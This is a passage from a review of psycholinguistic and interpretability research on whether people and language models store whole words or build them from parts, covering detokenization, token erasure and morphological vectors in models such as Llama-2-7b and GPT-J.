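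If frequency effects show that people store regular words, the same reasoning implies that they store ordinary phrases. Baayen and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the inference, because people would have to store an enormous number of phrases. For their own training material, they extracted almost 1.5 million different short phrases, built around a lexicon of 24,710 words, from about a quarter of the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words. A reader meets many more phrases over a lifetime.

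The size of the list is not conclusive, though. Alegre and Gordon argue the opposite about regular inflected words. They reason that people have a very large memory for language but limited capacity to compute while reading, so storing a form may be easier than computing it. A person also wouldn't need to store every phrase, only those that occur often enough to be useful.

Prediction could also explain why people respond faster to a common phrase, if "don't have to" leads readers to expect "worry". Evidence that a phrase behaves as a unit in grammar would be harder to explain by prediction. In Turkish, one suffix at the end of two coordinated nouns can apply to both. Turk and colleagues asked people to rate how acceptable such constructions were, and varied how common the coordinated phrase was. The phrase's frequency affected ratings for the suffixes meaning "-less" and "-maker", but not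 for those meaning "-having" and "-for". Familiarity apparently affects how people group words in some constructions, but not in all.

### Frequency effects without stored words

Baayen and colleagues built a model that has no entries for the written forms of complex words, yet shows frequency effects. It uses discriminative learning, which connects cues in the spelling directly to meanings. For a given meaning, each connection has a strength V. When the model meets a word, the strength of every cue in that word changes by

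ΔV = r × (1 − ΣV) if the word has the meaning, or

ΔV = r × (0 − ΣV) if it does not.

Here r is a learning rate, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues in the word. Cues absent from the word keep their old values. The sum makes cues compete, because once the letters of a word predict its meaning well, there is little left to learn.

Suppose a model learns to predict the meaning "hand" from single letters, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.1. Each letter's strength as a cue starts at zero. After the model is trained on "hands" once, each of the five letters has a strength of 0.1. These add up to 0.5, so the second time each letter gains only 0.05 and reaches 0.15. If "and" comes next, the strengths of its three letters add up to 0.45 although the meaning is absent, so each loses 0.045. The letters "h" and "s" stay at 0.15, while "a", "n" and "d" fall to 0.105. A word such as "lads"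 would then weaken "s" as well, leaving "h" as the best cue to "hand".

Reading "hands" also strengthens the letters in "hand" as cues to its meaning, so base frequency effects can arise without a stored stem. Surface frequency matters because common words have more influence on the strengths of the cues they share with other words. The full model uses letter pairs as well as single letters, and calculates the strengths at which learning would settle. To recognise a word, it adds up the strengths of the links from the word's cues to its meaning. A higher total gives a shorter simulated response time.

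Baayen and colleagues compared the simulated times with lexical decision times from a large English database. The correlation was 0.56 for simple nouns, 0.47 for present- and past-tense verbs and 0.25 for 3,003 derived words. The simulated times for the derived words showed effects of both surface and base frequency. The model also gave sensible results for unfamiliar words, since "-ness" activated its meaning more strongly than "-th" when attached to a new stem.

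The model's main weakness also showed up with the derived words. In the human data, surface frequency had about nine times as large an effect as base frequency, after statistical adjustment for their overlap. In the simulation, base frequency had the larger effect. Baayen and colleagues attribute this to words like "business", which the model treated as "busy" plus a suffix, and expect the balance between the two effects to improve if such words get their own meanings. That is plausible, but it would put whole-word information back into the model, even if the word's form is still not stored.

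Another objection is that the researchers gave the model units for the meanings of morphemes, though not for their written forms. In a simulation of the masked priming experiment with "corner" and "brothel", they assigned "archer" its own meaning plus that of "-er", and "brothel" only its own. The model produced similar priming for truly related pairs and pairs that only looked related, as in the original experiment. But the researchers had already specified which words contained a suffix's meaning, so the result doesn't show that learning can work without morphemes altogether.

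These objections don't answer the main challenge, which is that a model can respond faster to common forms without giving each its own entry. Frequency effects therefore can't establish what format memory uses. They do show that people retain some effect of their experience with particular words and phrases. "Storage" in this weaker sense is well supported, but we need further evidence to conclude that a word or phrase has a separate entry, such as a meaning that can't be derived from its parts.

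### Both at once

The evidence suggests that people can both store a word whole and break it into parts. In the human data on 3,003 derived words, surface and base frequency each had an effect after the analysis accounted for the other. Fleischhauer's dissertation on German participles combined several tasks and reached a similar conclusion. People appeared to represent regular participles such as "getanzt" (danced) by their morphemes and, from about the age of nine, also as full forms. Bybee, in *Diachronic and Typological Properties of Morphology and Their Implications for Representation*, proposes that people store frequent regular words whole and connect them to related words that share their parts.

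An average over many people and words can't show that one reader uses information about the whole word and about its parts on the same occasion. Some readers might retrieve a word whole while others break it into parts, or one reader might alternate between the two. But a reader who alternates still needs a memory that supports both.

People may also store a whole form without using it. Prasada, Pinker and Snyder showed participants a verb and asked them to produce its past tense. People produced "jumped" no faster than "boiled", although "jumped" is more common, which seemed to show that they don't store regular past tenses. Alegre and Gordon object that participants could see the stem and add "-ed" to it, even if they had also stored the full form. People may therefore store both a whole word and its parts, so evidence for using one as the unit of analysis does not count against the other.

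## Do language models assemble tokens into whole words?

Language models often receive words in pieces that have no meaning of their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Models still use such words correctly, so they must combine the tokens somewhere between input and output. Researchers call this detokenization.

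The term goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2022), who examined what makes individual neurons respond. In early layers, they found neurons that fired on the last token of multi-token words, famous names and compound words. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend". Some neurons in late layers seemed to do the reverse. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps a model write "stragglers" piece by piece. These were individual cases found by inspection, so they couldn't show how often models assemble words or how they do it.

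### From fragments to a word at the last token

Each layer of a model has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, weighting each earlier position. A feed-forward network then transforms the activation at each position separately. Neither part can use later tokens, so the model can usually combine the pieces of a word or name split across tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", only at the last token.

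*From Tokens to Words*, by Kaplan and colleagues, describes two stages in assembling tokens into a word. The tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the early layers, attention first carries information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". Feed-forward networks at that position then respond to the combination by adding an update that points toward the whole word. The activation there gradually changes from the vector for "appiness" into a representation of "unhappiness" that later layers can use.

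Many researchers now routinely read split words at the last token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which tests what models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 encode about words and their grammatical forms, does so based on this earlier work. Its use of the method reflects the idea's influence but isn't independent evidence for it.

### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues first gave Llama-2-7b something like a lexical decision task. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens from a collection of books and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between them. Each token kept its usual place, so the "ing" of "directing" still came last. A simple classifier then labelled each item as a word or a nonword, using the four labelled examples whose last-token activations were closest to its own.

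Guessing would be right half the time, and the classifier did little better in the first few layers. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. (The papers in this section number layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

The classifier might have picked up on tokens that often occur together, whether or not they complete a word. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also form a common sequence. Accuracy was only 61%. The control is imperfect because the activation there reflects one token fewer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that completing the word matters.

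When the classifier made mistakes, it tended to label rare and complex words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords, and nonwords that resembled real words, such as "nonwith", as words.

### Decoding the word

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the activation identifies a particular word, which a difference between words and nonwords doesn't show. They took words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and split them, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the activation at the last piece with the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. The nearest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time in layer 15, and 93.2% of the time in at least one layer. For words split by a typo, the figure was 66%.

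Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself puts an activation into words. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word with the activation of its last token. Llama-2-7b wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases when the activation came from layers 5 to 7. Overall, 77.4% of the words were readable in at least one layer. Most of these became readable after 3 to 5 layers, although some took up to 15.

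A model can repeat a word from an inserted vector only if the vector contains enough information to spell it. But the vector could contain just a list of fragments that attention has copied to the last position, without any representation of the whole word. Nonwords would be a useful control. If the model repeated "nonwith" as reliably as "northeastern", successful decoding would show only that the fragments had reached the same position, not that the model had combined them.

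Removing parts of the computation gives stronger evidence. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the feed-forward updates that resembled the whole word, and deleted them. Deleting these updates, which affected only about 5% of layers, reduced the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates made little difference. The test is partly circular, because it removes whatever resembles the word and then checks whether the result still resembles it.

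A second version avoids this problem by looking at the model's answers. Llama-2-7b named a country's capital 95% of the time when the country's name was intact and 88% when it was split. Deleting random updates reduced this to 74%, and deleting the updates that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. So the model uses the updates that resemble the name when it answers.

The 85% figure in the paper's introduction makes the frequency of such updates seem more certain than it is. The experiment that the paper describes in detail, on words with typos, found them for 70% of words.

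The attention weights fit the proposed order of events. Across 5,571 two-token words, the last token attended more to the token before it in layers 1 and 2 than single-token words did, and less from layer 3 to layer 17. This suggests that the model gathers the fragments early and then relies on them less.

The researchers also used the decoded activations to create new vocabulary entries, so that one vector could replace a word's several tokens. After a short training run that adjusted only these entries, Llama-2-7b correctly predicted 51.9% of tokens in Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2% using the original vocabulary. When the entries were made by averaging the tokens' embeddings instead, accuracy was 47.3%. A single vector can therefore replace a word's tokens with little loss of accuracy, and it contains more information than the average of their embeddings.

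### The words that never came out

Llama-2-7b never repeated 22.6% of the multi-token words, whichever layer the activation came from. Patchscopes may have missed the model's units for these words, in which case a better decoder could recover them. But if the model has no such units, even a readout with a perfect vocabulary can't identify the words from one activation.

Some of the evidence suggests that the words are missing from the model's internal lexicon. The classifier did badly on rare words, and Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B repeated more words than Llama-2-7b did. When Kaplan and colleagues looked for new vocabulary entries, they could decode 72.9% of the candidates from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. They suggest that the lexicon lacks many Arabic words.

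But a weak decoder would produce the same pattern. The model has to interpret a kind of vector it never received as input during training, then produce every token of the word in the right order. This is harder for long or rare words, and in languages the model writes less well.

Two later studies give reasons to doubt the decoders. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on four sizes of Qwen3.5. Larger models generally yielded more usable vocabulary entries, but the 4-billion-parameter version broke the trend. The researchers suspect that it tended to start writing out its reasoning instead of repeating the word. If so, its low score reflects how it responds to the prompt more than its vocabulary.

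Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the other reason in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave models questions split into single characters. On one set of science questions, their readout found at most 54% of the original tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, yet the model's accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. The readout found more in Llama-3.2-3B, 70%, but accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Unless Qwen can answer the questions without nearly half of the original tokens, the readout must have missed many tokens that the model represented.

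Researchers could estimate how often Patchscopes itself fails by running it on words that the model certainly has, such as single-token words in their normal form. If it missed 10% of those, the 77.4% success rate would imply that the model has about 86% of the multi-token words (0.774 / 0.9), leaving 14% missing instead of 23%. Researchers could also ask the model to define the words that Patchscopes missed. A correct definition would show that the model can use the word, although its representation might be spread over several positions and never combined at the last one. Without such tests, 23% is a rough upper limit on the share of words that this model doesn't represent as units.

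### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues looked for implicit words by testing how much information an activation still holds about nearby tokens. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. These simple classifiers take one activation and predict the token at the same position, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens.

At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens reasonably well in the middle layers. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy for both the current and earlier tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The same happened at the last token of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure" and suggest that the model overwrites the tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

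Llama-2-7b can often repeat a word from layers where erasure has already made the word's fragments harder to detect with linear probes. This makes it less likely that Patchscopes is only recovering a list of fragments. But the probes' accuracy may drop because the model has stored the fragments in a form that linear probes can't detect.

The researchers then turned erasure into a score for any sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q:

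ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i s(t, i) × δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

δ(t, i) is the drop between layer 1 and layer 9 in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token i places from position t. The sums cover every position t in the sequence and, for each position, the two tokens before it (i = −1 and i = −2). The sign s is +1 if the token at t + i is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. The extra term δ(q, 0) raises the score when the last token becomes harder to read from its own activation.

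"Calgary" consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". With invented drops in probability, the score works as follows.

| Activation at | Token that becomes harder to read | Drop | Sign for "Calgary" | Sign for "gary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ary" | "ary" | 0.6 | + | + |
| "ary" | "g" | 0.8 | + | + |
| "ary" | "Cal" | 0.6 | + | − |
| "g" | "Cal" | 0.3 | + | − |
| "g" | One before "Cal" | 0.1 | − | − |
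| "Cal" | One before "Cal" | 0.1 | − | Not counted |
| "Cal" | Two before "Cal" | 0.0 | − | Not counted |

The whole name scores 2.1 / 7 = 0.30, while "gary" scores 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 because it leaves out a token that the model also erased. An algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document, then accepts sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlap with one already chosen. To list a model's implicit vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once and averaged their scores.

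Only some of the sequences on the list are real words. The method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, the share was about 30%, and the top ten sequences included "storm" and "excursion" but also a row of 72 equals signs. The method also found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the texts, so a word's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the model doesn't assemble it.

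For Llama-3-8b, 5% of the Wikipedia sequences were multi-token words or names. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama-2-7b's, so more words are single tokens. The model's list of sequences also includes longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", and pieces of code. The model may treat some of these as units, as people seem to do with common phrases. But nobody has an independent list of a model's units, so Feucht and colleagues can't tell a real discovery from an error in their score.

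### How attention finds the other fragments

The experiments so far all required running a model on chosen text. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) instead used GPT-2's weights to calculate which tokens its first attention layer would combine.

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own weights for earlier positions. At the start, an activation is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Kamoda and colleagues multiplied out the formula for the attention score and got six terms. The one that depends only on the two tokens is

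T = (e_i · W_h · e_j) / (σ_i × σ_j)

where e_i and e_j are the vectors for the current and earlier token, W_h is a matrix belonging to head h, and the σs come from the model's rescaling step. A high T means that the head favours the earlier token whenever it meets the current one, whatever the rest of the text.

They fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated T for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest-scoring tokens were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head favoured "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then checked whether each head's scores could pick out pairs of tokens that often occur together in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it mainly favours repetitions of the same token.

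Two of the other terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. Attention can therefore link "iens" to "sap", the beginning of "sapiens", because "sap" is a likely match for "iens" and is right next to it.

This explains how the model can bring fragments together, but not how it turns them into a word or avoids merging neighbouring tokens from separate words. One layer may also be only a small part of the process in GPT-2. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that two larger versions of GPT-2 had done almost none of the assembly by the end of layer 1 and had done most of it only by layer 7.

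### Patching the assembly step

Busigin and Pinter tested causes directly with activation patching. They ran a model on two inputs, copied part of its computation from one run into the other, and measured what changed. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-7b and common words that they had split artificially.

To measure success, they compared the activation at each word's last fragment with the activation the model produces for the same word as a single token. They did this in layer 30 of 32, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Some splits worked much better than others. "Ad" + "vanced" led to almost the same predictions as "advanced", including "technology" as a continuation. But after "advance" + "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

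The researchers then paired a successful split with a failed one that shared its last token. "Po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), while "err" + "or" gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). Because the last token is the same, any difference between the runs must come from what attention brings over from the first token. Copying the output of layer 1's attention from the successful run into the failed one moved the failed run's activation an average of 53% of the way toward the successful run's word across such pairs, the largest effect of any single component.

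In other pairs the first token was the same, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, since attention carried nearly the same information in both runs. Copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. So attention delivers information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current token.

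Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Each wrote a vector that pointed only very slightly toward the whole word (an average cosine similarity of 0.053), so attention doesn't produce the whole word by itself. The same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but 6.2%, on a comparable measure, for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect isn't just what happens between any two neighbouring tokens.

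Words with more tokens take only a few more layers to assemble. For two-token words, patching in the last position's activation after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap, while six-token words took until layer 6. The middle tokens help by passing on information from the first. These layers are earlier than the ones where Kaplan and colleagues could decode words, but decoding tests when the word has become readable, while patching tests when the last position has the information that later layers need to finish the word.

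Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers needed depended on how a model represents position. Models that use rotary embedding, which encodes relative distance, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a vector for each absolute position, like GPT-2, needed 5 to 10.

However, each of these words had its own token, and the models had normally seen it in that form during training, so the experiments show how a model recovers from an unusual split. The words that matter most for choosing a readout vocabulary are those the tokenizer always splits, including many technical terms and names, and Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that models may handle these differently.

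### Tests on newer models

Yang and colleagues found that Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 assemble words even when every word is split into characters. They looked for the original tokens among the five best matches at each position. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of them, mostly in early layers. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, whose recovery rate fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more characters.

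They also tested whether the models used the recovered words. At the positions of a word's characters, they removed the part of the activation that pointed in the word's direction. Accuracy on the questions fell substantially when the removal started in early layers, but hardly at all when it started in late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. Preventing characters of the same word from attending to each other in the first five layers made the words harder to recover.

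Mehta and colleagues studied words that the tokenizer actually splits, in 14 languages. Their main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language, as for English. They found that models often assemble the beginning of a word before the whole. For example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Using Patchscopes, they could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last token in the fifth. They conclude that the internal lexicon also contains parts of words, which serve as steps toward the full form. "Lay" may be weaker evidence than "Layla", though, because so early in the model the activation could still be little more than a copy of "L" next to "ay".

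### A stored entry or a new composition?

None of this shows what the model does when it brings a word's fragments together. It might use them to look up an entry for the word stored in its weights, or it might compose a representation each time, using an operation it also uses for many other words.

A model seems to need stored knowledge of a word when the word's fragments give no clue to its meaning. Feucht and colleagues make this argument about "patrolling", which Llama-2-7b receives as "pat" and "rolling". Famous names are an even clearer case, since nothing in "Michael" or "Jordan" reveals that Michael Jordan played basketball. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combined the parts of each name, and the feed-forward networks in layers 2 to 6 turned them into a representation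 from which the researchers could read the sport. They compare this representation to an embedding for several tokens at once.

Nanda and colleagues found that the lookup was spread over several layers that depended on one another. They rejected the idea that particular neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and output everything the model has learned about that person in one step. Kaplan and colleagues likewise describe a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer.

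Busigin and Pinter favour composition over lookup. They multiplied the output of layer 1's feed-forward network by factors from zero to four. The match with the intact word improved smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at one, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a threshold or a step. This doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the network had produced it. If the network had retrieved a stored vector, adding half of that vector would also have moved the activation part of the way.

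A better test would vary what goes into the network. For "err" + "or" and "po" + "or", researchers could mix the two attention signals, starting with only the one from "err" and gradually increasing the share from "po". The output should stay close to one word and then switch to the other if the network looks up entries, but change gradually if it composes. A lookup spread over several layers could also produce a gradual change, so a sudden change would be more informative.

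Researchers can also test models on unfamiliar words. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so researchers can search it to check that a combination of tokens never occurs there. If a model represents a new but transparent word as well as a familiar one with the same structure, it doesn't need a stored entry for the new word. If it does much worse even though the fragments are equally common, experience with the particular combination matters. As with frequency effects in people, that wouldn't settle whether the experience has created a separate entry.

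Targeted damage could test more directly whether a model has a separate entry for a word. If researchers could remove "patrolling" from the weights and leave other words with "pat" or "rolling" intact, a separate entry would be the natural explanation. Retraining the model to give different answers about the word would not be enough. In the discussion of *Fact Finding*, Nanda pointed out that such training may leave the old information in place and add something elsewhere that cancels it out.

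## Do language models reuse word parts as people do?

A language model may combine the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness" into one representation without connecting it to "happiness" or "unkind". In that case, it has only learned which tokens go together. A model that does make these connections has something like the reusable stems and affixes that people seem to store alongside whole words.

Common words pose the opposite problem, because the model never receives their parts. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, points out that "government", "governance" and "governor" are each a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary. The model receives each token as an entry in a list, and nothing about these three entries shows that they share "govern", so it can only learn that they are related from how the words are used.

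### "Walked" as "walk" plus a vector

Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, tested whether models represent an inflection, such as the past tense, as a fixed change to the vector of the base word. They collected pairs like "walk" and "walked" in which both words are single tokens, subtracted the base word's embedding from the inflected word's, and averaged the differences:

v_past = (1/n) × Σ (e_inflected − e_base)

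Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "walk" at (3, 1), "walked" at (3, 3), "jump" at (1, 2) and "jumped" at (2, 4). The differences between past and present are (0, 2) and (1, 2), and their average, (0.5, 2), is the past-tense vector. If "call" is at (2, 0), adding this vector gives (2.5, 2), which the model may or may not treat as "called".

Reif and colleagues fed such sums to Llama-3-8B in place of ordinary embeddings and used Patchscopes to see which word the model interpreted each sum as. The table shows how often Patchscopes recovered the right word from at least one of the first ten layers.

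| Change to the base word | Target has its own token | Tokenizer splits the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 96% of about 800 | 56% of about 3,400 |
| Past tense | 81% of about 600 | 29% of about 2,900 |
| "-ing" form | 93% of about 200 | 34% of about 3,200 |
| Comparative adjective | 83% of 30 | 36% of about 400 |
| Capital first letter | 89% of about 6,000 | 85% of about 8,400 |
| Derived word, such as one with "un-" or "-er" | 45% of 51 | 3% of about 31,400 |

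The right-hand column is the better test of reuse, because the words with their own tokens were also used to calculate the average differences. Its scores are much lower, but they probably understate what the model can do, because Patchscopes can miss words that a model represents.

Derived words did worst, and the model often returned just the base word. This matters for the comparison with people because much of the evidence that people decompose words comes from derived words like "cleaner". But the vocabulary contained only 12 usable pairs for "-er" and three for "un-", so the averages may have been too noisy to work. Reif and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that models encode rare relations less regularly.

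The vector for capitalization worked better on split words than the vector for any inflection, but a capital letter is not a morpheme. So a successful vector shows only that a relation between words is regular, and grammatical inflections are just one kind of regular relation.

Results also varied between languages. When the researchers read the sums directly, before any layer had processed them, inflected adjectives without their own token came out correctly 89% of the time in Russian, 60% in Spanish and 7% in German. The Russian figure comes from only 94 words.

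### A vocabulary without "walked"

The researchers then removed inflected and capitalised forms from the vocabulary. They had found about 24,600 English words among GPT-4's tokens. Treating "walk" and "Walk" as the same word reduced these to 17,700, and merging inflected and derived forms with their bases left 14,300.

For Llama-3-8B, they replaced about 10,000 tokens with sums of base words and change vectors, in both the model's input and its output. They left out derived words and any split words that had failed the earlier test. After a short training run that adjusted only the change vectors, the model averaged 62.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for the original.

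Some scores changed more than that average. The score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 66.5 to 58.2, and the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 22.1 to 18.5. Both tests count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording. Reif and colleagues suspect that the model's last layers had learned to distinguish "walk" from "walked" in ways that the sums don't fully reproduce.

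A model can use a stem and an inflection as separate components when researchers supply them that way, but this doesn't show that it splits "walked" into these parts when it receives the usual token. It may even turn the sum of the two into its ordinary representation of "walked". For comparative adjectives with their own tokens, the success rate rose from 40% at the embedding to 83% in the early layers, but some of that rise must come from having ten more chances to succeed.

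A comparison between models suggests that those that store more whole words rely less on composing words from parts. The vectors worked best in models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, whose vocabularies contain 8,000 to 10,000 English words, and less well in Falcon3 and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 40,000. A shared past-tense vector is less useful in a model that has a separate embedding for nearly every form. But these models differ in many other ways, and a model with weak vectors may still encode the same grammar in a more complex way.

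### Rules or resemblance

People can also apply word parts to words they have never seen. The two main explanations are that they apply a rule, such as "add -ness to an adjective in -ish", or that they follow the pattern of similar words they know. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on GPT-J, an open model trained on a public dataset, the Pile.

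The researchers tested GPT-J on English suffixes that turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives with each of these four endings, such as "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns occurred in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness".

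To interpret the choices, they fitted two simpler models to real words from the Pile. One extracts rules and applies the most reliable one that fits the new word. The other stores every example and chooses the suffix whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new word. Each model has two versions, one that counts each distinct word once and one that counts every occurrence.

The versions of the analogy model can disagree, as they do on the invented adjective "pepulative". Among real adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so a model that counts each distinct word once predicts "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. When the model counts every occurrence, similar words like this one shift its prediction toward "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also chose.

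For "-able" and "-ish", all four versions agreed with GPT-J equally often, so regular suffixes can't distinguish between the two explanations. For "-ous", the analogy model that counts occurrences agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, significantly more than the best rule model (66%). For "-ive", the difference (69% to 66%) was not significant. The evidence for analogy from new words therefore comes mainly from "-ous", and even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of words.

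Hofmann and colleagues also looked for frequency effects in real words. They argued that if GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, its confidence in the word shouldn't depend on how often the word appeared in its training data. They measured confidence as the gap in log probability between a noun that occurs in the Pile and its rival that doesn't. The gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred 10 times or fewer, even with the most regular suffixes. They concluded that GPT-J handles none of these adjectives by rule.

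This rules out a system that forms every regular word afresh and stores nothing about it, but not one that has a rule and also stores common regular words, as in the dual-route race. Training also raises the probability GPT-J gives to frequent words, so the confidence measure would probably show a frequency effect however the model forms new words.

When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the analogy model that counts each distinct word once predicted their majority choices best.

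| Adjective ending | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, every occurrence | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ive" | 76% | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| "-ous" | 64% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

GPT-4 disagreed with people more often than it agreed, so it did worse than guessing, which would give 50% with two options. Hofmann and colleagues explain that people go by how many different words follow a pattern, while a model gives more weight to words that occur more often. They suggest that larger models may be less human-like in this respect, but two models, both several generations old, can't establish a trend.

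They also found that people rate rare words as more familiar when the words have recognisable parts, such as "precancellation". GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than equally rare words without them. The two measures aren't really comparable, because a model is trained to match its probabilities to how often words occur, while people aren't trained to match their familiarity ratings to word frequency. Asking a model for ratings too would have been fairer.

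### When tokens cut across meaningful parts

If a model uses the pieces it receives as clues to meaning, badly cut pieces should mislead it. Haslett tested this with Chinese characters, most of which contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the character's meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the radical for "grass". Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and the people who assigned the bytes ordered the characters by radical. Characters that share a radical therefore often begin with the same token, though with many exceptions.

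Haslett used the exceptions to separate the two influences, asking GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 whether two characters contained the same radical. After adjustment for similarity of meaning, a shared radical raised GPT-4's probability of answering "yes" by 57 percentage points, and a shared first token raised it by 22. For GPT-4o, the shared radical raised it by 37 points and the shared token by 54. GPT-4o's examples were harder because its larger vocabulary splits only the rarer characters, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that shared tokens mislead it more easily.

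All three models also rated pairs of characters as closer in meaning when both began with the same token, although this question didn't mention radicals. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by about 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.3 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama 3.

Badly cut tokens can distort the parts of a word or character, and a single token for the whole can also hide them. When GPT-4 was asked whether two characters shared a radical, and they did, it gave "yes" an average probability of 99% if each character took three tokens. The probability fell to 22% if each was a single token, although the single-token characters were much more common and should have been more familiar. Adding more whole words to the vocabulary would therefore not solve the problem for any task that depends on the parts.

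To test alphabetic writing, Haslett gave the models groups of five words in 12 European languages and asked which was the odd one out. One English group was "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in the suffix "-ing", but GPT-4's tokenizer splits "whimpering" so that its last token is "pering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd last token 34% of the time and Llama 3 picked it 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

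When the fifth word had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90% of the time, so they were much more sensitive to the suffix than to where the tokenizer split the word. The token boundary still had a slight effect, but the models clearly had information about suffixes that didn't depend on receiving each suffix as a separate token.

Paying attention to tokens is often reasonable, even when they look wrong to a linguist. Haslett and Cai found that words with a token in common often share a morpheme that doesn't match the token. For example, "encodings" and "encodified" share the token "enc", which points to "code" even though it isn't a morpheme. Among word pairs that shared both a GPT-4o token and a morpheme, the token and morpheme had the same spelling only 42% of the time.

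How much the tokens help depends on the script. With GPT-4's vocabulary, shared tokens were a better guide to meaning than shared strings of the same length in about 30 of the 41 languages, and those 30 all use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. With GPT-4o's vocabulary, the same was true in nearly all 41. In Arabic, 63% of the words in the sample begin with the same byte, so a token that contains only that byte carries almost no information about meaning.

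### Turkish endings and Hebrew patterns

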